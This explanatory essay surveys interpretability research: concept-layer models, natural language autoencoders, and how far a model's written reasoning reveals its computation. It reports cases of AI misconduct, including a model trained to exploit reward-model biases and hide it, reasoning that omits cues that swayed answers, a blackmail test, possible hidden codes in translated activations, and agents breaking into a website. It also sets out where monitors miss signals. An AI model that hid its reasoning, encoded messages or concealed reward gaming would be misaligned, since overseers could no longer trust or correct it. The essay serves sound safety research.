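Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines what the model's unlabelled units represent. One represents British spelling, and another represents broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text file. Others represent typing errors, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages.

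To label a concept, the team multiplied its direction by the output layer's weights and looked at the tokens it promotes most. If these are words such as "colour" and "favourite", the label is obvious. The method suits a language model because it describes what a concept does to the output. But it favours concepts that raise the scores of a recognisable group of related words. A concept that tracked, say, how close a sentence is to its end might promote unrelated tokens and look like noise.

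All the examples have ordinary names. They are missing from the vocabulary in the same way as "scales" in the reptile example, probably because Guide Labs built its list mostly from the topics of passages, and spelling is not a topic. We cannot tell from them whether the model also has features that no one could name.

The unknown concepts also score lower on a coherence measure computed from the model's representations. Most fall around 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for the known ones, though the two ranges overlap a good deal. A language model that saw each concept's top tokens and label rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10. Guide Labs takes this as a sign that the unknown concepts are not filler. But its own paper warns that a language model can give a fluent name to a group of unrelated words and then rate that name as coherent. The company used human judges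 to guard against this, but only for the known concepts.

### Do the labels drive the output?

Soon after the release, simulus objected to the whole approach in *simulus shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Simulus argued that training a model to produce readable concepts might make it look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The same risk arises when developers penalise a model for what a read-out shows.

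The objection fails in its simplest form because the named concepts directly affect the model's output. A concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the token's score, so deleting the term changes the score by exactly that amount. Steering raised the presence of the chosen concept from 0.03 to 1.07 before the model had any training in responding to steering. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes removing a concept's contribution in the concept layer before it can affect the text. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) traces harmful output, such as instructions for explosive devices, to named concepts and suppresses them. The developer picked these examples, but they would hardly be possible if the labels were only decorative.

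A concept's name can still be inaccurate even though the arithmetic guarantees the size of its contribution. The paper gives the example of a concept called "sports" whose score also carries hidden information about gender. The calculation would correctly predict the effect of changing that score, but the label would be incomplete. The researchers also tried to suppress the concept of academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its direction. Words about publishing became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because the direction had been suppressing them. The label had described only the words that the direction promoted. The researchers now lower only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes, which solves the practical problem but leaves the label incomplete.

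The concept layer also comes after the rest of the network. By the time it divides h into parts, features that appear nowhere in the division may already have determined the next word. If that word is "Wiley", for example, it may be attributed to the known concept "academic publishing" when an earlier, unnamed feature produced it. Guide Labs promises an exact account of the last step and says that this does not make every part of the network understandable.

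Steering acts on those earlier layers, where a direction is not guaranteed to keep a single meaning. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports one direction that steers ordinary language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. It also reports pairs of directions that each produce one task when added separately, but an unrelated task when added together. Steerling's output layer does not have this problem, because it only adds up contributions. The earlier layers do more than add, so a direction that brings out publishing at one strength could do something else at another.

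## What is lost when a model's activations are translated into English?

Guide Labs had to train Steerling around its list of concepts. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, work on a model that is already trained and can use any English words. One copy of the model turns each activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations measures how much the translation loses. However, a translation can lose information for reasons other than missing words, and it can also preserve a feature without naming it.

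### Training the two translators

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy that writes the text the verbalizer and the copy that reads it the reconstructor. They train the two together.

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation, h, at one layer and one token.
2. The verbalizer receives h in the place where a word's representation would normally go, and writes a text, z, of four or five short passages.
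3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs its own version of the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its version closer to h. It also makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of text that led to a close match.

Both copies learn from the same error,

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over many activations and texts. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with that of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the average activation, h̄:

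FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Minimizing the error does not require z to be readable or even related to the activation's content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts cut off at random points and asked it to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learned to produce these lists from the activations at the same points, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it had learned in the warm start.

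After the warm start alone, when the verbalizer writes text in the style of a summary, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they recovered about twice as much of the variation. The warm start also influences what the texts are about, because the verbalizer first learns to describe activations from another model's guesses about what they contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied carefully.

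### What the missing 20 to 40% could be

The simplest reason for loss is that a short text is imprecise. Suppose an activation is a single number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the verbalizer can write only "low" or "high". The reconstructor's best estimates are then 0.25 and 0.75. The variance of the original number is 1/12 and the average squared error is 1/48, so the FVE is 0.75. A quarter of the variance is lost even though every concept involved has a word, and writing out a few digits would recover nearly all of it. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the verbalizer has fewer than 500 tokens to describe them.

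Imperfect training also causes some of the loss. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on 16 specialised chips. Longer training would presumably recover more, but nobody can tell from the curve where the gains will stop.

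Some of the variation may be noise that the model never uses, and a good description could leave it out. Only the loss that remains after accounting for brevity, imperfect learning and noise would be content that English cannot express, and the FVE doesn't separate it from the rest. Allowing longer texts would show how much of the loss comes from brevity, and longer training would show how much comes from imperfect learning. Finding the noise requires testing whether the model uses the missing part.

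Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is a poor measure of whether a text keeps the information that matters to the model's output, because it weights features by how much they vary. Suppose an activation contains two independent numbers, one with a variance of 3 that affects nothing and one with a variance of 1 that determines the model's answer. A text that describes only the first has an FVE of 0.75 but loses the answer, while one that describes only the second preserves the answer with an FVE of 0.25.

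The Claude results show a similar mismatch. The system for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller models, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet its texts did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The three models differ in other ways, so a comparison within one model is more informative. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained such systems on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and tested them repeatedly during training. One test checked whether the texts revealed when a book was written, and another whether they mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model solved without writing out any steps. Both scores improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information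 more useful for reconstruction replaced information useful to a reader.

### Putting the reconstruction back

Researchers can see directly what matters by replacing the original activation with one rebuilt from its translation and letting the model continue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and the translation of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers edited the translation to describe a mouse, rebuilt an activation from it and replaced the original with it.

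After the replacement, Haiku 3.5 consistently ended the line with "mouse", so the text evidently carried the information needed for the rhyme. The same replacement did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. This may be because the system for Haiku worked on a layer where earlier research had located the rhyming plan, while the plan in Opus may be mostly at another layer or spread over several tokens. The reconstruction may also have been too inaccurate to change the output.

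This experiment tests only whether a change to one word, the name of an ordinary animal, reaches the model. Measuring the overall loss would require putting unedited reconstructions back into the model on many texts and checking how much its next-word predictions change. If they hardly changed, the missing 20 to 40% would be mostly noise. If they became much worse, something useful would be missing, though a longer English description could still have included it.

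Sparse autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained. They rebuild the activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and people or language models label the directions afterwards. A direction doesn't need a name to enter the dictionary, so the unexplained part cannot be due to a lack of words. It may contain features that the dictionary never learned, or information that is not a sum of directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the gaps in these dictionaries are hard to predict, and that their own method might in principle read information that sums of directions miss.

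The two remainders could therefore be checked against each other. Suppose the sparse autoencoder finds a direction that affects the model's behaviour, and that direction is still missing from the rebuilt activation after longer texts and more training. It would then be a good candidate for an unnamed feature. A large remainder in either method alone is not good evidence of one.

### Could the text contain a hidden code?

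Training for reconstruction can make the text unreadable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up. The two copies had come to use words in a way that improved reconstruction but meant nothing to a reader. This is similar to leakage in a bottleneck model, where the exact value of a concept's score carries extra information, except that here the exact choice of words would carry it.

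The finished systems produce readable English, but the text could also contain a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by altering the texts before passing them to the reconstructor. If the order of the passages or the choice between "big" and "large" carried information, changing it would lower the FVE.

| Change to the text | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the passages | Small drop |
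| Paraphrase | Small drop |
| Translate into French | Small drop |
| Rewrite to make it coherent | Large drop |
| Summarise in two or three sentences | Large drop |

For the first three changes, the drop did not grow during training, which is good evidence against a code based on wording. The last two changes also remove content, such as claims that contradict each other, so they should cause a drop. That drop may have grown late in training.

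Paraphrasing does not detect a code based on meaning. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a white jacket whenever some unnamed feature is present, and the reconstructor learns the connection. The French version still mentions the jacket, so the FVE stays the same, while a reader sees only an odd detail. A rewrite for coherence would probably remove the jacket and lower the FVE. The large drops in FVE are consistent with such a code, but equally consistent with the loss of ordinary information. Nobody has shown that the Claude systems use a code like this.

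A reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer would provide a stricter check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores each text with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer. Any private convention between the verbalizer and its original reconstructor should help the independent one less. The paper also judges each claim separately, since a text with a good overall score can still contain false statements.

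Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their systems would probably use a hidden code with enough training, although they have not observed this. The quality of the writing already declines steadily during training. The warm start and the penalty on unusual wording help keep the text close to normal English, but training to reduce reconstruction error favors any departure from it that makes the reconstruction more accurate. A rise in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore ambiguous, because the verbalizer can improve it either by describing the activation better or by using words to encode information other than their meaning.

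### False details

Even when a translation is in plain English, many of its claims are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model had been reading, which are easy to verify. One activation came from a passage about Korean historical records, and its translation named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. Such mistakes are typical, since most false claims still relate to the subject, and claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recur in the translations of neighbouring tokens are also more reliable.

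The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting a single true claim from a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. For example, the name of the wrong Korean source still gives the reconstructor a good deal of information about the activation.

This matters for unnamed features because a false detail might be the nearest wording for something the activation really contains. A reader would dismiss the detail as an invention, but it would still help the reconstructor. The deletion test cannot distinguish such a detail from an error that happens to be close to the truth, and the differences were noisy.

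Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims with 50 further rounds of training, in which a language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. The texts became substantially more accurate but less sensitive to concepts artificially added to the activations. They did not get meaningfully worse on the other tests. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same reward throughout training, however, the texts became vague and full of hedges. All their tests cover things that have names, so the tests would not detect the loss of an unnamed feature that had survived only as a false detail.

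### What the texts reveal that the model does not

The translations can contain information that the model fails to give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with three properties that might help a model predict the next word: the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They worded each question 32 ways and gave Qwen3-8B either the document itself or only the translations of four to eight of its own activations from that document. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from the translations.

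"Native language" is an ordinary phrase, so a missing word cannot explain why Qwen did worse with the document. Qwen's training had apparently not taught it to report what it had picked up. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents, so models differ in what they can report even in the same language.

Some scores hardly changed whatever the researchers tried. One test measured how well the translations revealed whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer to a question, meaning that the answer would have been different without the hint. They got no better at this after the first 100 rounds. Bazzani and Mossing think the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, the translation loses little, because the activation held little of this information to begin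 with.

Anthropic's audit is a more demanding test, and it allows a comparison with sparse autoencoders. The audited model was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It had also learned to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, a second AI model, had to find the common cause of these odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the translations and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

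The sparse autoencoder had a direction for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model's biases. The verbalizer could still write "reward model bias" because the phrase is ordinary English. Free text therefore has an advantage over a fixed list of features when a rare concept can be described in familiar words.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model. The researchers had trained both tools on general data, but the verbalizer's weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the result as drawing out what the audited model knows, which is what an audit needs. It is still unclear how much of a given text came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer. The translations also didn't help when the auditor had access to the documents from the first stage of training,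 where a simple search worked well.

The choice of layer also affected the result. The successful system read activations from just before the middle of the network. Another, trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular biases but never the link to reward models. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar in models that had learned to keep a secret word. For six of the words, translations of an early layer revealed the secret more reliably, even though the verbalizer had trained only on a later one. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once also helped. Information missing from one translation may therefore have an English word but be easier to read from another layer.

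Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning the model cannot examine it or put it into language. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off, may be unable to state the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations. The trigger may be an ordinary word, so this too is a limit on what the model can report and not necessarily on what English can express. The verbalizer might share the limit because it starts as a copy of the same model. The researchers don't know how much this restricts their method, though they saw no sign of it in their audits.

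### Identifying a state without explaining it

An English description can be good enough to rebuild an activation accurately without telling a reader what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with a description in two parts. The first links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor uses only the first part, replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the reconstruction score. If the new claim did change the score, it would do so by moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original or further from it, whether or not the claim was true.

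They find support for this in the deletion test. False claims related to the subject help reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if only closeness counts. If the reconstruction score measured truth, both kinds should be equally worthless. However, all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test gives no direct evidence about claims about what the model is doing.

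The objection also affects unnamed features, because the reconstructor consists of the model's own early layers. If a translation quotes a line of the input, the reconstructor can process that line and compute many of the same features again, even if the translation doesn't describe them. Similarly, an estate agent with no word for a house's sea view can write down the address, and a colleague who drives there will see the view and set the right price. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translations sometimes quote the input word for word, but that most of the text is not quotation. The translations cannot copy the whole input, because the input passages are longer than the translations.

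An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not mean that the text puts 70% of the activation into words a person could learn from. Some of that 70% may be features that the text only points to, and much of the missing 30% may be detail for which words exist.

Steering experiments answer part of the objection, because they test the text against the model's behaviour. In the couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rebuilt activations from both the original text and the edited one, and subtracted the first from the second. They then added this difference, Δ, to the model's real activation at the line break:

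h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength Opus 4.6 stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. It might also have worked for an uninteresting reason, since a direction built from a text full of mice could make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the translations of its activations did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the translated text and added the resulting difference to the activations at a single token. This edit changed only the description of the reward and did not tell Opus to write an odd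 number, yet Opus gave odd numbers much more often than when the researchers added a random direction. The setup is fragile, though, and the original behaviour did not appear in Anthropic's public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice. They doubt that this makes it a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers would respond to steering in the same way. They are right, but their objection matters less if an auditor only wants to know whether the reward influenced the answer. Steering shows that it did, but not whether the model intended to deceive the user.

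They suggest using the same method as a routine check, editing each claim about the model's purposes and rebuilding the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score is not evidence for the claim. If it changes, steering can test whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This would catch many false explanations, but it only tests claims already in the text, so it cannot find a feature that the text omits.

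### Use as a monitor

Omissions matter most when developers rely on the translations to notice misbehaviour. The evidence is mixed on whether translations reveal when Claude suspects it is being evaluated. In Anthropic's tests, they showed this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracks whether a prompt looks artificial would behave the same way.

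In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, however, the suspicion appeared less often in the translations than in Claude's own writing. The researchers translated only 50 tokens from each response, which could run to several thousand, so they could easily have missed the relevant place. But even the translations of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not contain it, although the concept had a name and the model had just used it. A concept's absence from a translation is therefore weak evidence that the model is not using it.

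Translating one activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of translations by averaging neighbouring activations and translating the average. This helped reveal when a model had made up a fact, because the signs were present throughout the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the answer and averaging diluted it. An unnamed feature could be spread out or concentrated in the same way, so a developer who doesn't know what to look for cannot choose in advance how many activations to average.

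In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort from fully explaining models' mechanisms to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This research includes monitors that inspect activations directly, as these translators do. Lindsey thinks improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors is increasingly urgent, because a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less of its thinking.

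## Does reading a model's written reasoning miss what has no word?

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is part of the computation, unlike a translated activation. Still, a feature can affect the answer without appearing in the text, and this often happens even when the feature has a name.

### How much a word can carry

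A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the corresponding ceiling for activations. If d of an activation's numbers can vary freely and each has B distinguishable values, then m activations can carry

m · d · log₂ B

bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers, the size Steerling uses, could carry 4,096 bits even if each number were only "high" or "low". That is as much as about 250 tokens. The formula assumes that every combination of values can occur, which is unlikely in a real network.

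A model can make up for the difference by writing more, so lack of room rarely explains why something is missing from the text. In the A-and-B example, the unnamed feature B was a single bit. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) describes a memory task that requires 110 to 281 bits of information. In theory, 7 to 17 tokens could hold that much, but a language model needs longer wording to decode it reliably.

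A model can also pass information to later tokens without putting it into words. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers and can use the activations stored for earlier tokens. Suppose a 50-layer model detects an unnamed feature at layer 10 while reading a question. Hundreds of tokens later, layers 11 and above can still read that feature from the stored activations, even if no written word depends on it.

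However, this route carries information only from earlier layers to later ones. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that a late layer's result can reach an earlier layer only as a written token. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform in one pass must therefore pass an intermediate result through the text, but a feature that the model can detect and use within a single pass need not be written down.

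When a fresh model receives only the written reasoning, anything the text does not convey is lost. A model that also receives the original question can detect the unnamed feature again for itself.

### Cues that go unmentioned

Researchers test how often written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer by planting a cue in a question, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that study acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit such cues for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

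Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a cue as influential if the model switched to the cued answer, then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the cue. The table leaves out the sixth cue, which only changed the order of the options and rarely had any effect.

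| Cue | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists it as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the cue 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

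These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's cues were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judge may have applied a broader standard. A second check, which accepted most plain mentions of a cue, put the rate for the professor cue at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Some answers may also have changed by coincidence, in which case there was no influence for the model to report. Omissions were common in the experiments, but the results don't establish a reliable rate.

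Written reasoning can also omit an influence without stating anything false. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a cue may bias each step slightly, so that its effect builds up without showing in any one sentence. It proposes restarting the reasoning many times from different points to see where the answers begin to shift. Conversely, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that a model may mention a cue only while checking its answer at the end, even though the cue played no part in the reasoning.

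Every cue in Young's table was an ordinary English sentence or label that the model could have copied. The results therefore show what models leave out when they could have said it, but provide no direct evidence about what they can't put into words. A feature without a word would be harder to test this way, because researchers would have to add it to a question and remove it without changing anything else, and they would not know what to look for in the reasoning.

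### Reasoning without words

A closer test is to let a model reason without words and see whether it does better. Normally, a model turns its last activation into a score for every token, picks one token, and takes that token's list of numbers as its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method from Meta that feeds the last activation back in instead of picking a token. They first trained a model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with these activations, one step at a time.

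The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle. The puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA, consist of rules such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to work out which category somebody belongs to. ProsQA contains more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer. The last two rows show models trained on Coconut's schedule but without vectors to pass on.

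| Method | Arithmetic | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same schedule, fixed "pause" tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same schedule, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but nearly all of that gain must come from the training schedule, because the method in the last row comes within 1.5 points of Coconut without using any vectors. Hao and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the vectors' ability to hold several possible next steps at once, where a written word commits the model to one. The vectors clearly helped on arithmetic, but written reasoning helped more.

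Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, confirmed this by training models that could each answer immediately, reason in words or reason in vectors. On the logic puzzles, reasoning in vectors scored within 0.4 points of answering immediately. Both methods beat written reasoning on ProsQA, with vectors ahead by up to 7.4 points. On arithmetic, written reasoning beat reasoning in vectors by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

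Later methods have narrowed the gap between reasoning in vectors and reasoning in words on arithmetic. CODI, from 2025, trains a model to reason in vectors while matching one of its activations to that of a version that reasons in words. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparison, CODI scored 42.2% with GPT-2, compared with 41.6% for written reasoning. With a larger model, it scored 56.0%, compared with 59.4%. It also needed less than half as many steps. So far, speed is the main benefit of dropping words in these experiments.

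*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Soft Thinking, another method from 2025, which feeds a mixture of word vectors back into the model, weighted by how likely each word is. If "yumpus" and "rempus" are both likely, the mixture keeps both options open, which a single written token could not do. Both options still have words, so a vector could outperform text even when everything it carries can be named.

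The tasks are also badly suited to finding useful steps that words cannot express, because numbers and categories all have names. The squiggles that Shahgir and colleagues used with vision-language models would make a better test, since written reasoning made one model worse at matching them. If reasoning in vectors raised accuracy on them well above that of immediate answers, and practice alone did not, that would be much stronger evidence of such steps.

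### Translating the vectors back

The vectors can be partly translated back into text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten tokens that each vector would most likely have produced and searched them for the steps of a known correct solution. In one problem, the task is to find the total time somebody spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The vectors yielded 30, 40 and finally 70, the steps a person would write down.

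When a model answered correctly, the search found a complete solution 65–93% of the time, depending on the model. It found solutions to other problems only 2–8% of the time, so the matches are not just luck. But the search accepted numbers from the question as part of a solution. With those numbers excluded, the rate for three of the four models was only 8–17%, because their vectors contained the results of steps but not the numbers used to compute them.

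A second method, which doesn't require the solution, is to guess a step from the decoded numbers, change one number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes as predicted. For Coconut on GPT-2, this produced a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three.

Even a successfully translated vector could hold other information. A GPT-2 vector has 768 numbers, and the ten most likely tokens describe only a small part of what they could hold. Both methods look for arithmetic steps, so neither could detect an unnamed feature stored alongside them. The models had also learned from written solutions. Coconut scored 14.4% on arithmetic, slightly worse than answering immediately, when Hao and colleagues trained it on vectors from the start instead of gradually replacing written steps.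 Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that models that learn to reason in vectors during initial training might be much harder to translate.

Decoding a number from a vector also doesn't prove that the model uses that number. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found the same kinds of decodable pattern in models that do not feed their activations back. They then removed the vectors when testing trained models, with the following results for GPT-2.

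| Model | ProsQA | Vectors removed | Arithmetic | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut and CODI evidently depend on their vectors for arithmetic but not for the puzzles. The model in the middle row did better at arithmetic without them. Its training had kept returning to stages with fewer vectors, so it may have gone back to writing out the steps. Training may also explain some of the ordinary Coconut model's drop, because without the vectors it had to answer in a format it no longer practised.

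Developers can train a model's reasoning vectors to be easier to translate into words. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes vectors trained together with a decoder that turns them into written steps. For about half of the questions, the decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in the right order, a higher share than for any method it was compared with. When the researchers edited a question to change one of these results, the decoded steps usually changed to match, and the answer followed them far more often than in the other methods. For the other questions, the missing steps may have had no words, the model may have skipped them, or the decoder may have failed.

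### Rewarding and penalising the text

Training can change what written reasoning reveals. When developers penalise signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning, those signs can disappear without the behaviour improving. Korbak and colleagues warn that gentler pressure, such as rewarding short reasoning or final answers that look good, might also make the reasoning less informative, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Leakage in concept models is a similar effect.

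Developers can also reward reasoning for being informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward based on the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, which is high if reading the reasoning makes the output easier to predict. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing for different reasons, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. According to the paper, it is not yet clear how well the improvement would last through further training.

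Such a reward might lead the model to describe an unnamed feature it had previously left out, or to signal the feature in a hidden code, as a translated activation might. Either would increase the mutual information. The paper separates reasoning that lacks the relevant information from reasoning that contains it in a form people cannot understand. Monitors did get better at predicting the models' behaviour, so at least some of the added information must have been readable.

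### The case for keeping reasoning in text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to protect models' written reasoning. Hard tasks force a transformer to write out some of its steps. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to, and they have written remarks such as "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Because models learn from human text, they mostly use words in their normal senses. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design.

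Later experience supports the practical part of this argument. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, that the agents' written reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues on legal grounds that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

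Recurrent depth, the technique in Kahn's title, weakens the first of the two reasons. A model that uses it runs some of its layers several times before writing the next token, so it can complete more steps without writing anything down. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used the technique in Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, Astra still has to write out long chains of reasoning. Several critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

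Models may need to write less even without such changes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. Other parts of training can make them better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Neither ability directly measures how much a monitor would miss, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

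Written reasoning has always given limited coverage of unnamed features. The networks that predicted pain from knee X-rays or recognised frogs from invisible changes to pixels worked in one pass, with no written steps. A language model that examines an X-ray could use an unnamed feature in the same way. It might write that the patient is probably in severe pain, then reason about treatment. Every later step could be accurate and easy to check, but the reader would still not know what in the image led to the judgement about pain.

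## Can people learn or invent words for unnamed features?

The network that predicts knee pain responds to something in the X-ray that radiologists have not described. Suppose they start calling it "frosting". The word is useful only if a radiologist can recognise frosting in a new X-ray without running the network, use it to predict the network's output, and change that output in the way she expects by adding or removing frosting. A word can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Hewitt and colleagues point out that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

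### Learning from examples

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet much of what it learned matches what people know. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear models on its activations to predict human concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They recovered many of these concepts at least in part. But the concepts mostly matched the network's earlier layers, and most of the patterns that an automatic search found in later layers remained unexplained.

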